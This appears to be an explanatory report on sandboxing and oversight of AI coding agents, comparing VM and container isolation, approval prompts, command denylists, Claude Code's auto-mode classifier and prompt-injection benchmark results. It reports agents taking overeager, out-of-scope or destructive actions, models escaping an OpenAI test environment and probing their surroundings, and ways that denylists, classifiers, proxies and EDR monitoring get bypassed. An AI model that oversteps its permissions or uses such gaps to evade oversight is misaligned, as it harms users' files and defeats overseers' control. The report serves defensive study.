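Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine made the agent less reliable. If the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run either, so it couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, where the file and network limits still apply to every program the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed to reach programs on the host.

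Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact. That is plausible for hostile code in a package, which still runs inside the virtual machine. But a flaw in the loop or the local tools now affects software that already runs on the user's computer. Anthropic leaves company administrators to decide which local MCP servers to allow.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that the virtual machine isolating the agent also hid its activity from EDR. EDR runs on the host, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single hypervisor process. The programs and files inside belong to a separate kernel, which EDR can't inspect.

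Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that logs collected afterwards are no substitute for live monitoring. Ghosh's Tracekit Box instead runs each job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card and records what crosses the virtual machine's boundary. A service on the host handles every command sent in, every outbound connection and every file change sent back, and a separate signing program approves and records each one. The agent can't alter this record, but a program started inside the virtual machine leaves no trace unless its activity crosses the boundary. An investigator could see that a connection was refused, but not which program attempted it.

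### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM on the developer's computer, combines a strong kernel boundary with several weaker ones. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five:

- **Hypervisor.** Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel. The agent can become administrator inside, because Docker relies on the virtual machine to contain it.
- **Network.** Ordinary (TCP) connections go through a proxy on the host, which allows only those that match a rule. Most other kinds of traffic are off by default.
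- **Docker Engine.** The agent gets a separate copy of Docker's background service inside the microVM. It can build and run containers without access to the host's service.
- **Workspace.** The user can share the project folder directly, give the agent a private copy, or share nothing.
- **Credentials.** The proxy adds the keys for AI services to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the microVM unless the user puts them there.

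A stronger kernel boundary doesn't make the whole sandbox stronger, as the workspace layer shows. By default, Docker's run command shares the current folder directly, and the agent can change everything in it, including git hooks, build files and editor settings. Some of those files run code on the host when the developer next commits a change or opens the project. Codex and Claude Code make git hooks read-only, so their lighter sandboxes protect the developer better on this point. Docker warns users to treat the changed files like a contribution from someone they don't trust, and to check the hooks separately because git's usual list of changes doesn't show them.

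Clone mode closes this gap. The agent works on its own copy of the project, and its changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. It can still read the original folder, including password files that git ignores. Either mode leaves two other openings. Programs in the sandbox can use the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, to log in or sign data on the user's behalf, although they can't read the keys. MCP servers that the user has registered to run locally do so on the host, outside the microVM.

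### SideKernel and how many people use a sandbox

Strong isolation helps only the people who turn it on. Prasakis (2026) surveyed users of coding agents about what kept them from using sandboxes, then built *SideKernel*, a microVM sandbox for Macs, based on their answers.

Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used an isolation environment, 7 had stopped and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. The reasons those 35 gave were that they had never considered it (21), knew of no good option (11) or thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort (9). The 33 current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again and about network connections (8 people each), followed by sharing files (7). Only 4 said the sandbox was slow. For this group, inconvenience was a bigger obstacle than the start-up times that most technical papers measure.

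This is weak evidence about developers in general. Prasakis recruited people through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, and calls the results anecdotal. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share to be well below 38.2%. However, the question's wording could have made the figure too low. Codex sandboxes its commands by default, and 7 of the 35 people who had "never" used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Some of them probably had a sandbox running and didn't count it. The survey suggests that many technically skilled people run agents without choosing any separate isolation, but it can't give a reliable rate.

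SideKernel runs a small Linux kernel in a microVM on Apple's Virtualization framework. It shares the current folder automatically, and the user can save installed tools for the next session. A proxy on the host adds the Claude login to requests, so the login doesn't stay inside the microVM. The user can also block all internet access except to Anthropic's model service. Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. For example, when a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the host without asking, which could expose a malicious service there.

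Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests, each of which checked only whether a built-in feature existed, such as file sharing or saved settings. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did better than Docker on file sharing, but it passed only three of the five network tests, partly because it has no user-defined allowlist. Docker passed all five. Prasakis wrote and ran the tests and built one of the products, and did not measure speed or resistance to attack. The scores are useful as a list of features, but they aren't evidence that SideKernel is safer or that more people would use it.

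### Do mature components hold?

Anthropic concludes from its three products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." It reports that its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, but that its own network proxy failed, letting files leave Cowork for an allowed domain. A reasonable explanation is that skilled attackers have tested the widely used components for years, while few people outside Anthropic had examined the proxy.

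Ghosh's results fit this pattern. Ghosh fed large amounts of malformed input to Tracekit Box's own code for handling connections, secrets and file changes, and found nine faults, all since fixed. But Ghosh tested only this new code, so we can't conclude that Firecracker had fewer faults. Anthropic's evidence has a similar bias, since its reviewers concentrated on the newer parts. The proxy's failure was also more a design mistake than a sign of immature code. The proxy correctly allowed a domain on its list, as a much older proxy with the same list would have done.

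Mature components have also failed. The seven container escapes that Moore and Zenla list involved widely used software, and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues write in *Airlock* (2026) that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and wrong settings. Anthropic's claim rests on its experience with three products, and the company knows only about the escapes it has detected. The claim is a good reason to review new code first, but it is weak evidence that a hypervisor will contain more capable models.

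Airlock, designed by Abdollahi and colleagues, keeps an agent's file and network limits in force even if the agent takes over its own virtual machine's kernel and the host. The software that enforces the limits runs in a second virtual machine, and special processor hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. In tests on a development board that approximates this hardware, file performance and the delay for small messages worsened by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by 51 to 70%. The design also requires changes to the processor's firmware and both machines' kernels. If Anthropic's lesson is right, attackers are most likely to find a weakness in that new code.

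## How does a sandbox differ from the scaffolding that makes an agent competent?

Scaffolding gives a model tools, information and procedures that help it finish its work, while a sandbox prevents some of the effects the agent could otherwise cause. Engineers therefore judge the two by different measures and often have to make opposite design choices. Scaffolding and sandboxes are easy to confuse because they often come in the same download and users may configure both in the same settings file.

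### What scaffolding adds

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding agents and divided a harness into seven subsystems. For each subsystem, the table gives the simplest version they found and a much more elaborate one. Mini-SWE-Agent, Aider, OpenHands and OpenCode are open-source agents.

| Subsystem | What it does | Simple version | Elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Runs the model's requests, decides when to stop and recovers from errors | Mini-SWE-Agent: a plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with several tool calls running at once |
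| Model integration | Builds the prompt and communicates with the model's provider | Mini-SWE-Agent: one prompt template | OpenCode: nine base prompts for different families of models |
| Tools | Let the model act | Mini-SWE-Agent: a shell | Claude Code: 43 tools |
| Memory and context | Choose what the model sees and keep information between sessions | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history of one session | Codex: a background agent that collects lessons from past sessions |
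| Safety and permissions | Decide what may run | Mini-SWE-Agent: caps on cost and steps | Codex: command rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox |
| Orchestration | Divides work among sub-agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add features | Mini-SWE-Agent: replaceable Python components | Codex: a marketplace for plugins |

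In the earlier example of repairing auth.ts, tools let the model read and edit the file. Memory can supply the project's test command if the agent worked it out in an earlier session. Context management shortens old output so the latest error still fits in the prompt. Meanwhile, a sub-agent could search the rest of the project for code that depends on auth.ts.

The loop can also organise the work. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found five basic patterns in 13 open-source coding agents. In the most common one, the model takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Other agents write a plan first, or run tests after each edit and send the failures back for repair. Some make several separate attempts at the task, and a few explore a tree of alternative edits and go back when a branch looks poor. Eleven of the 13 combine several patterns. The number of tools ranges from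 none in Aider, where the user chooses the files, to 37 in Moatless Tools.

Scaffolding can matter as much as the choice of model. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested two models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. xAI's own model, Grok 4.5, did better in Grok Build (82.0%) than in Codex (76.8%). All these runs had administrator rights and an open network, so the agents could do much the same things with either scaffold, but they differed in what they chose to do. The comparison can't show which part of the scaffold made the difference, because the prompt, tools and interface all changed together.

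Lin and colleagues, whose experiment Barbaste and colleagues cite, let software improve a very simple harness automatically and then measured each component's contribution separately. Long-term memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3, and code that runs between the model's turns by 2.2. The new system prompt, used alone, lowered it by 2.3 points.

But more scaffolding doesn't always make an agent more successful. In spring 2026, Mini-SWE-Agent's developers reported that it solved over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Developers of far larger agents reported between 69.1% (Codex) and 77.6% (OpenHands). Barbaste and colleagues warn against ranking agents by these figures, since the tests used different models and settings. They still conclude that most of the code in large agents serves purposes other than solving the task, such as safety,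 the user interface and support for extensions.

### One program, two purposes

Barbaste and colleagues count safety controls as one of the seven subsystems, so Codex's sandbox is part of its harness in their scheme. That makes sense for a study of source code, which has to cover the whole program. But the sandbox has a different purpose from the loop, the tools and the memory, which help an agent accomplish more. It blocks certain actions even when they would help with the task.

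The two are also separable in practice, so a user can often change the sandbox and keep the scaffolding. Hermes, one of the largest agents in the study, has no operating-system sandbox of its own and can run its commands in any of six interchangeable environments. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, has none either, and its documentation argues that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Omnigent, a program from Databricks that coordinates other companies' agents, wraps Claude Code in its own sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in one.

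Some controls in the safety subsystem are not sandboxes. OpenCode can hide a forbidden tool from the model, but this removes an ability only if no other tool has the same effect. An agent without an editing tool can still change files through the shell. Hermes blocks twelve patterns of destructive commands, such as those that erase a disk, even after the user has turned off approvals. The patterns match the text of a command, so they don't cover every program that could have the same result. A read-only mount covers both cases because it applies to every tool and program.

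### The contrast as sets

Let E be the set of effects that an agent can cause with its tools and authority. An effect may be a single change or the result of a long series of steps, such as "auth.ts passes its tests" or "an SSH key reaches an unknown server". Let B be the set of effects that the sandbox permits. What the agent can still cause is the overlap of the two sets:

E ∩ B

Adding a second sandbox that permits the set B₂ leaves E ∩ B ∩ B₂. This is a subset of E ∩ B, so the second sandbox may remove nothing further, but it can't restore anything the first one blocked.

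Scaffolding changes how likely the agent is to choose each effect, for example by running the tests after an edit and sending the errors back to the model. It also often enlarges E. If the first tool is a shell, as in Mini-SWE-Agent, that tool enlarges E the most, because a shell can do almost anything the user's account can do. Many of Claude Code's 43 tools therefore add convenience and accuracy but barely enlarge it. A connector with its own login to a company's issue tracker does enlarge E.

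The two also have different measures of quality. If S is the set of effects that solve the task, then

success rate = the probability that the agent's chosen effect is in S

blast radius = the greatest harm among all effects in E ∩ B

The success rate is an average over many tasks, so an agent that fixes 95 bugs out of 100 is very good. The blast radius depends on the worst case, so if an SSH key can leave the machine by 100 routes and a sandbox closes 95 of them, the worst possible effect is as bad as before. Removing effects from E ∩ B can never increase the blast radius, but it can raise or lower the success rate.

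B has to include everything the sandbox actually permits, even effects that get through because of a flaw. A second sandbox therefore helps less if it relies on the same faulty kernel, because the same forbidden effect may be in both B and B₂. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment. Its technical report recommends several overlapping controls for each security objective, each independent of the others.

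### How the measures shape the design

If one of 43 tools in the scaffolding has a bug, the agent does worse on the tasks that need it, though the model can often use another tool instead. A gap in one sandbox rule may make the worst-case damage as bad as it would be with no sandbox. So it makes sense to add parts to scaffolding as long as they help on average, but to keep a sandbox small enough for someone to check all of it. Keeping the sandbox small follows "economy of mechanism", one of the eight principles Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975.

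A sandbox can be large. Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in operating-system sandbox takes many thousands of lines of code and is among the largest parts of a harness. Codex supports three operating systems with different mechanisms, which probably explains much of its sandbox's share of the code. Only the part that must work correctly for the limit to hold needs to be simple. On Linux, Codex leaves enforcement to bubblewrap and the kernel, so its own code mainly has to translate the user's settings into the right instructions. A mistake in that translation could still leave a gap in the sandbox.

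Scaffolding and sandboxes should also handle inexact requests differently. A model editing a file may slightly misquote the passage it is replacing. OpenCode then tries up to nine ways of finding the intended text, some of them approximate. This makes more edits succeed, and a test will often catch a wrong match. Approximate matching would be dangerous in a sandbox, because treating a requested folder as a permitted one with a similar path would grant access that nobody had approved.

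A sandbox should instead refuse whenever it can't apply a rule. Davidovich and colleagues followed this principle in their experiments. Before each run, a program checked that the restricted environment blocked forbidden operations and several attempts to get around its limits, while still allowing permitted operations. If a required check failed, they discarded the environment and started a new one. By contrast, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start, a fallback suited to scaffolding.

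Developers also tune scaffolding to particular models. OpenAI's servers supply Codex with different prompts for different models, and OpenCode gives GPT models a different file-editing format from most other models. A sandbox shouldn't need such adjustments. Davidovich and colleagues applied the same limits to twelve combinations of model and harness, without telling the agents about the limits. A company can therefore keep the rules when it replaces the model, but it still has to review them, because a more capable model may find a gap that the previous one missed.

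### When a broker adds authority

E ∩ B covers only the effects that pass through the sandbox. Many agents also use a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf under fixed rules. If R is the set of effects that the broker will cause on request, the agent's full reach is

(E ∩ B) ∪ R

The broker can only add to this total. For example, it might upload finished code to a server that the sandbox can't contact. If the broker's rules are too loose or its code has a flaw, R grows, and so does the agent's reach, even though the sandbox works as designed. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small test with one model. They found that a sandbox without network access prevented harm but blocked useful uploads, and that a mediator outside the sandbox restored the uploads but also delivered secrets. In OpenAI's incident,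 the package service through which agents reached the internet was also outside their sandbox.

Whether a broker makes an agent safer depends on what access the agent would have without it. If the key is in the sandbox, the agent can use it for anything the key and the network allow. A sound broker reduces that access, for example by allowing only one kind of request. But if the agent would otherwise have no access, adding a broker increases what it can do.

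### OpenAI's test of harness and prompt

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how prone a model is to compromise computers outside its task. It uses ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise outside computers could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with Codex's production harness and system prompt. The baseline used the shorter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

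The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI gives no baseline rate or number of runs, and it changed the harness and the prompt together. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes a drop of more than 100-fold but attributes it to the ChatGPT harness. If the production harness removed some routes to other computers, that restriction could explain part of the drop, but OpenAI presents the result as an example of steering a model's behaviour.

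A prompt that encourages a model to stay within bounds makes some choices less likely but does not change E ∩ B. The model can still produce the same commands, and the shell will still run them. Suppose a model attacked outside systems in 20% of runs and a better prompt cut this to 0.2%. A company that started 1,000 independent runs could still expect about two attacks, with an 86% chance of at least one.

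Anthropic makes the same distinction about its own models, writing that training, system prompts and classifiers (models that screen inputs or actions) "shape only what the agent tends to do". On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but in 5 to 6% of cases when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. We therefore can't infer what a persistent attacker can achieve from a low rate in ordinary use.

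Companies have begun to move some rules out of the prompt. Barbaste and colleagues found that, between April and July 2026, the rule against committing changes to a project's history disappeared from Codex's newest prompts and software settings took over its role. They regard this as part of a wider shift from instructions that the model reads to settings that the platform enforces. A setting can make an action impossible, provided the code that enforces it works reliably.

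An agent's tendencies still matter a great deal, because only its behaviour or a later review protects against a backdoor in a file it is allowed to edit. A model that rarely attacks its surroundings also has fewer chances to find a flaw in the sandbox. Restrictions can make these attacks more frequent. OpenAI found that the models in its incident had learned during training to probe their environment, especially when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected.

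### Do sandboxes also help agents work?

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) offers an objection to this division, because on its account a sandbox is partly scaffolding. Zhou, Chai and colleagues describe the sandbox as a "cognitive boundary" that simplifies an agent's environment. It removes irrelevant files and other leftovers, rules out dangerous actions and makes the workspace easier to inspect. It also lets developers reproduce a failure and return to an earlier state. In their view, a good environment helps a model the way a shopping list helps a person, by turning a hard problem of memory into an easier one of recognition.

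Restrictions can't add solutions, so they can't raise the best success rate that a perfect agent could achieve. But real agents often choose badly. If a sandbox removes options that lead nowhere, an agent may pick good ones more often, which would raise its average success rate.

However, several of the benefits that Zhou and colleagues list don't come from restriction. A fresh container gives an agent a clean, reproducible start even if the agent has administrator rights and open network access inside it. Davidovich and colleagues' experiment helps separate the effects of restriction from those of a clean start, because every run began in a fresh, isolated environment and only the restrictions varied. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders, and could contact only 205 listed domains and their own provider's servers.

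This policy lowered the success rate of all twelve combinations of model and harness by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their cost per task by 16% to 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required a forbidden action. For those tasks, E ∩ B no longer contained any effect in S, so no model or scaffolding could have solved them. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. These figures slightly exaggerate the loss, because the benchmark's automatic checks rejected some valid solutions.

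Most of the drop on those 82 tasks came from removing administrator rights, which alone lowered success to 66.9%. The remaining limits on files, the network and privileges lowered it by only another 1.8 points. Agents on a developer's laptop usually run without administrator rights, so the drop from sandboxing them may be closer to 1.8 points. This estimate is rough because the tasks were written for unrestricted containers and the agents had to discover the limits through errors.

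The loss also depended on how well the limits suited the task. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Agents often put extra effort into these 32 tasks, for example by building a tool from source when they couldn't install it the usual way.

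If the restrictions had usefully simplified the work, results on the 50 unaffected tasks should have improved, but they didn't. That counts against the strongest reading of Zhou and colleagues' argument, though it isn't conclusive. The policy let agents read files everywhere, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding irrelevant files helps them concentrate. Every run also had a fresh environment, so the experiment can't measure the value of clean state, which may well be large.

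A sandbox can increase useful work indirectly, by making users more willing to let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but it doesn't make the model better at programming. Anthropic, which supplies a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended, points out that a tight boundary lets people relax their supervision.

### Memory limits and benchmark scores

Limits on computing resources also affect how competent an agent appears. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Segato compared six resource settings on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the processor time and memory the benchmark recommends and shut it down if it used more. The loosest setting had no cap. Scores under these two settings differed by 6 percentage points, more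 than the gap between many top models on public leaderboards.

With the memory cap set at the recommended amount, a brief jump in memory use could end a run, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. At three times the recommended amount, these errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory made new approaches possible.

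For example, in one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight cap the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which fits within the cap. A tight limit therefore favours models that use lean methods by default, and a benchmark score partly measures how well a model's usual methods suit its sandbox.

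The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless they know that the tests used the same resource settings. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Segato's method to set new limits. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that don't affect the results, including an eight-hour time limit for every task.

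The same measurements are useful to anyone who caps an agent's memory in everyday work. A cap set at exactly the expected need causes crashes unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's test, a cap of about three times that amount avoided most of these crashes. On a large enough machine, such a cap would still stop a runaway process before it used all the memory.

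## Why not ask the user before each action?

A coding agent can pause before each risky action and ask the user to approve it. During the repair of auth.ts, the scaffolding would show the user each proposed command and wait for an answer. Anthropic launched Claude Code with these approval prompts as its main defence. The agent could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network.

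Two other methods judge actions one at a time without interrupting the user. With a command denylist, the scaffolding blocks any command that matches a forbidden text pattern. With an automatic reviewer, a second model compares each action with the user's request and allows or blocks it. With a sandbox, the limits are set before the task starts, and the operating system applies them to every command without checking whether the command makes sense.

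### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Within weeks of the launch, the company noticed that people paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, a problem known as approval fatigue. These approval rates don't measure safety well, because most prompts probably concern routine commands, and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The share of dangerous commands that users refuse is a more useful measure.

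To measure that share, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more often.

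People do seem to think harder about some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, though some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger. Plans probably get more thought because each one comes up once and describes the whole job in plain language.

A command is often hard to judge from an approval prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A user who approves a short command that starts a setup script also approves everything in the script. In their tests, Codex turned even simple edits into multi-line commands, the longest of which had 330 characters.

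Many users stop reading prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the agent's overall direction. The figures don't show whether experienced users prevent more harm. An interruption can cut short a long stretch of misdirected work, but it usually comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more complex commands and users run several agents at once.

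### What the sandbox's 84% reduction means

In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits can run without approval. This figure measures convenience, since turning off approval entirely would eliminate every prompt without protecting users. Whether the sandbox makes users safer depends on what it blocks.

Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly, because users may consider 16 prompts more carefully than 100. The paid testers refused dangerous commands more often when they had seen fewer prompts. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the prompts that remain. Those prompts also matter more, because many of them request access to a new network host or permission to run a command outside the sandbox, and a careless approval removes part of the protection.

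A sandbox that blocks legitimate work can bring approval fatigue back. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites and builds. The agent then kept asking to run the commands without restrictions, and some users responded by turning the sandbox off.

### Command denylists

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that most of the real command denylists researchers tested in 2026 were fragile. Like the blocked patterns in Hermes, denylists check a command's text, not its effect, so an equivalent command or a harmless-looking script can get past them.

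Longer denylists don't solve this. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, in 4,700 lines of code, and about 150 in Claude Code. A denylist can still catch a common accident when the agent uses the obvious command and isn't looking for a way around the rule, but it can't reliably cap the damage.

Lists of permitted commands have a similar weakness if they include a programming language. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows any action a Python program can perform. Claude Code ignores such broad rules when its automatic reviewer is on, because they would let the most powerful commands bypass the reviewer.

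### How auto mode works

Auto mode is Claude Code's automatic reviewer. It became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar reviewers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each one. It checks them against more than twenty rules, including rules on destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work.

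The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The scaffolding removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool output so that text planted in a file can't reach the classifier directly. But without tool output, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether that number came from a list of the user's own jobs.

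The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through any action it flags before making a final decision. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, which went beyond the scope of a harmless request. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. Because there were only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer needless blocks.

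In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Even a modest miss rate adds up over a long project. Suppose an agent attempts five risky actions and the classifier's errors are independent. The chance that at least one action gets through is

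1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. Real errors are probably related, since a classifier that misreads a vague permission once may well misread it again. If it always made the same decision on all five actions, the chance would be only 17%, but then all five would get through together.

### Is an automatic reviewer better than a person?

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands it had shown the paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and did no worse late in a session. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

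Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

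Independent tests have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to compare Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They later added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and resubmitted the recorded actions to the reviewers. The table shows the results for Claude Code.

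| Test of auto mode | Risky actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overeager actions and ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | No figure |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 81% | 20% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026, resubmitted unchanged | 67% | 42% |
| The same November actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

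Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Part of their 81% also comes from actions that the classifier never saw, because edits to project files skip review. These edits made up more than a third of the agent's changes, and some of the files controlled jobs or stored data.

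The November results suggest that vague requests cause most of the remaining misses. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so the reviewers could not have known them. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Stating the limits cut the miss rate on these actions in every product, to 20–26% in Codex and 20% in Qwen Code. When the agents themselves received the limits and repeated the tasks, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

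The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but real users would have to write their own. The reviewers also remain inconsistent. In three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16. In one test with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the likely damage seemed small. A sandbox rule works the same way every time, provided the limit can be expressed in terms of files, hosts or system calls.

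### How well do models resist prompt injection?

The model's resistance to planted instructions matters to every method that judges actions one by one, because a model that ignores an attack never proposes the harmful action. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100. The older Opus 4.5 did far worse on a benchmark from the same firm. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

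If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The measured rate was lower, so some situations seem to resist repeated attacks, but making 100 attempts instead of one still raised the success rate from 4.7% to 63%.

Newer models have improved further. In another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded against the Sol version in OpenAI's tests, compared with between 2.94% and 3.77% across three versions for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Hidden instructions are the greater concern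 for coding agents, which constantly read files and command output.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Auto mode explains little of the Claude result, since the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with it off. The attacks were also designed against the older Opus 4.7, and 72 scenarios are too few to rule out that a few per cent of new ones would work. Willison wants more independent confirmation before treating the problem as solved.

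### Reviewing changes after the agent makes them

Zhong and colleagues propose judging an agent's effects instead of its commands. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

Among the incidents and attacks with a known location, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside it, where most sandboxes let an agent change or delete files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports, while prompt injection contributed to 21. People are more likely to publish disasters than uneventful sessions, so these figures show what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

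This review led to YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the user's original untouched, but shows the agent the file system as if the change had been made. The agent can't approve its own changes. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of changed files and decides whether to apply or discard the changes.

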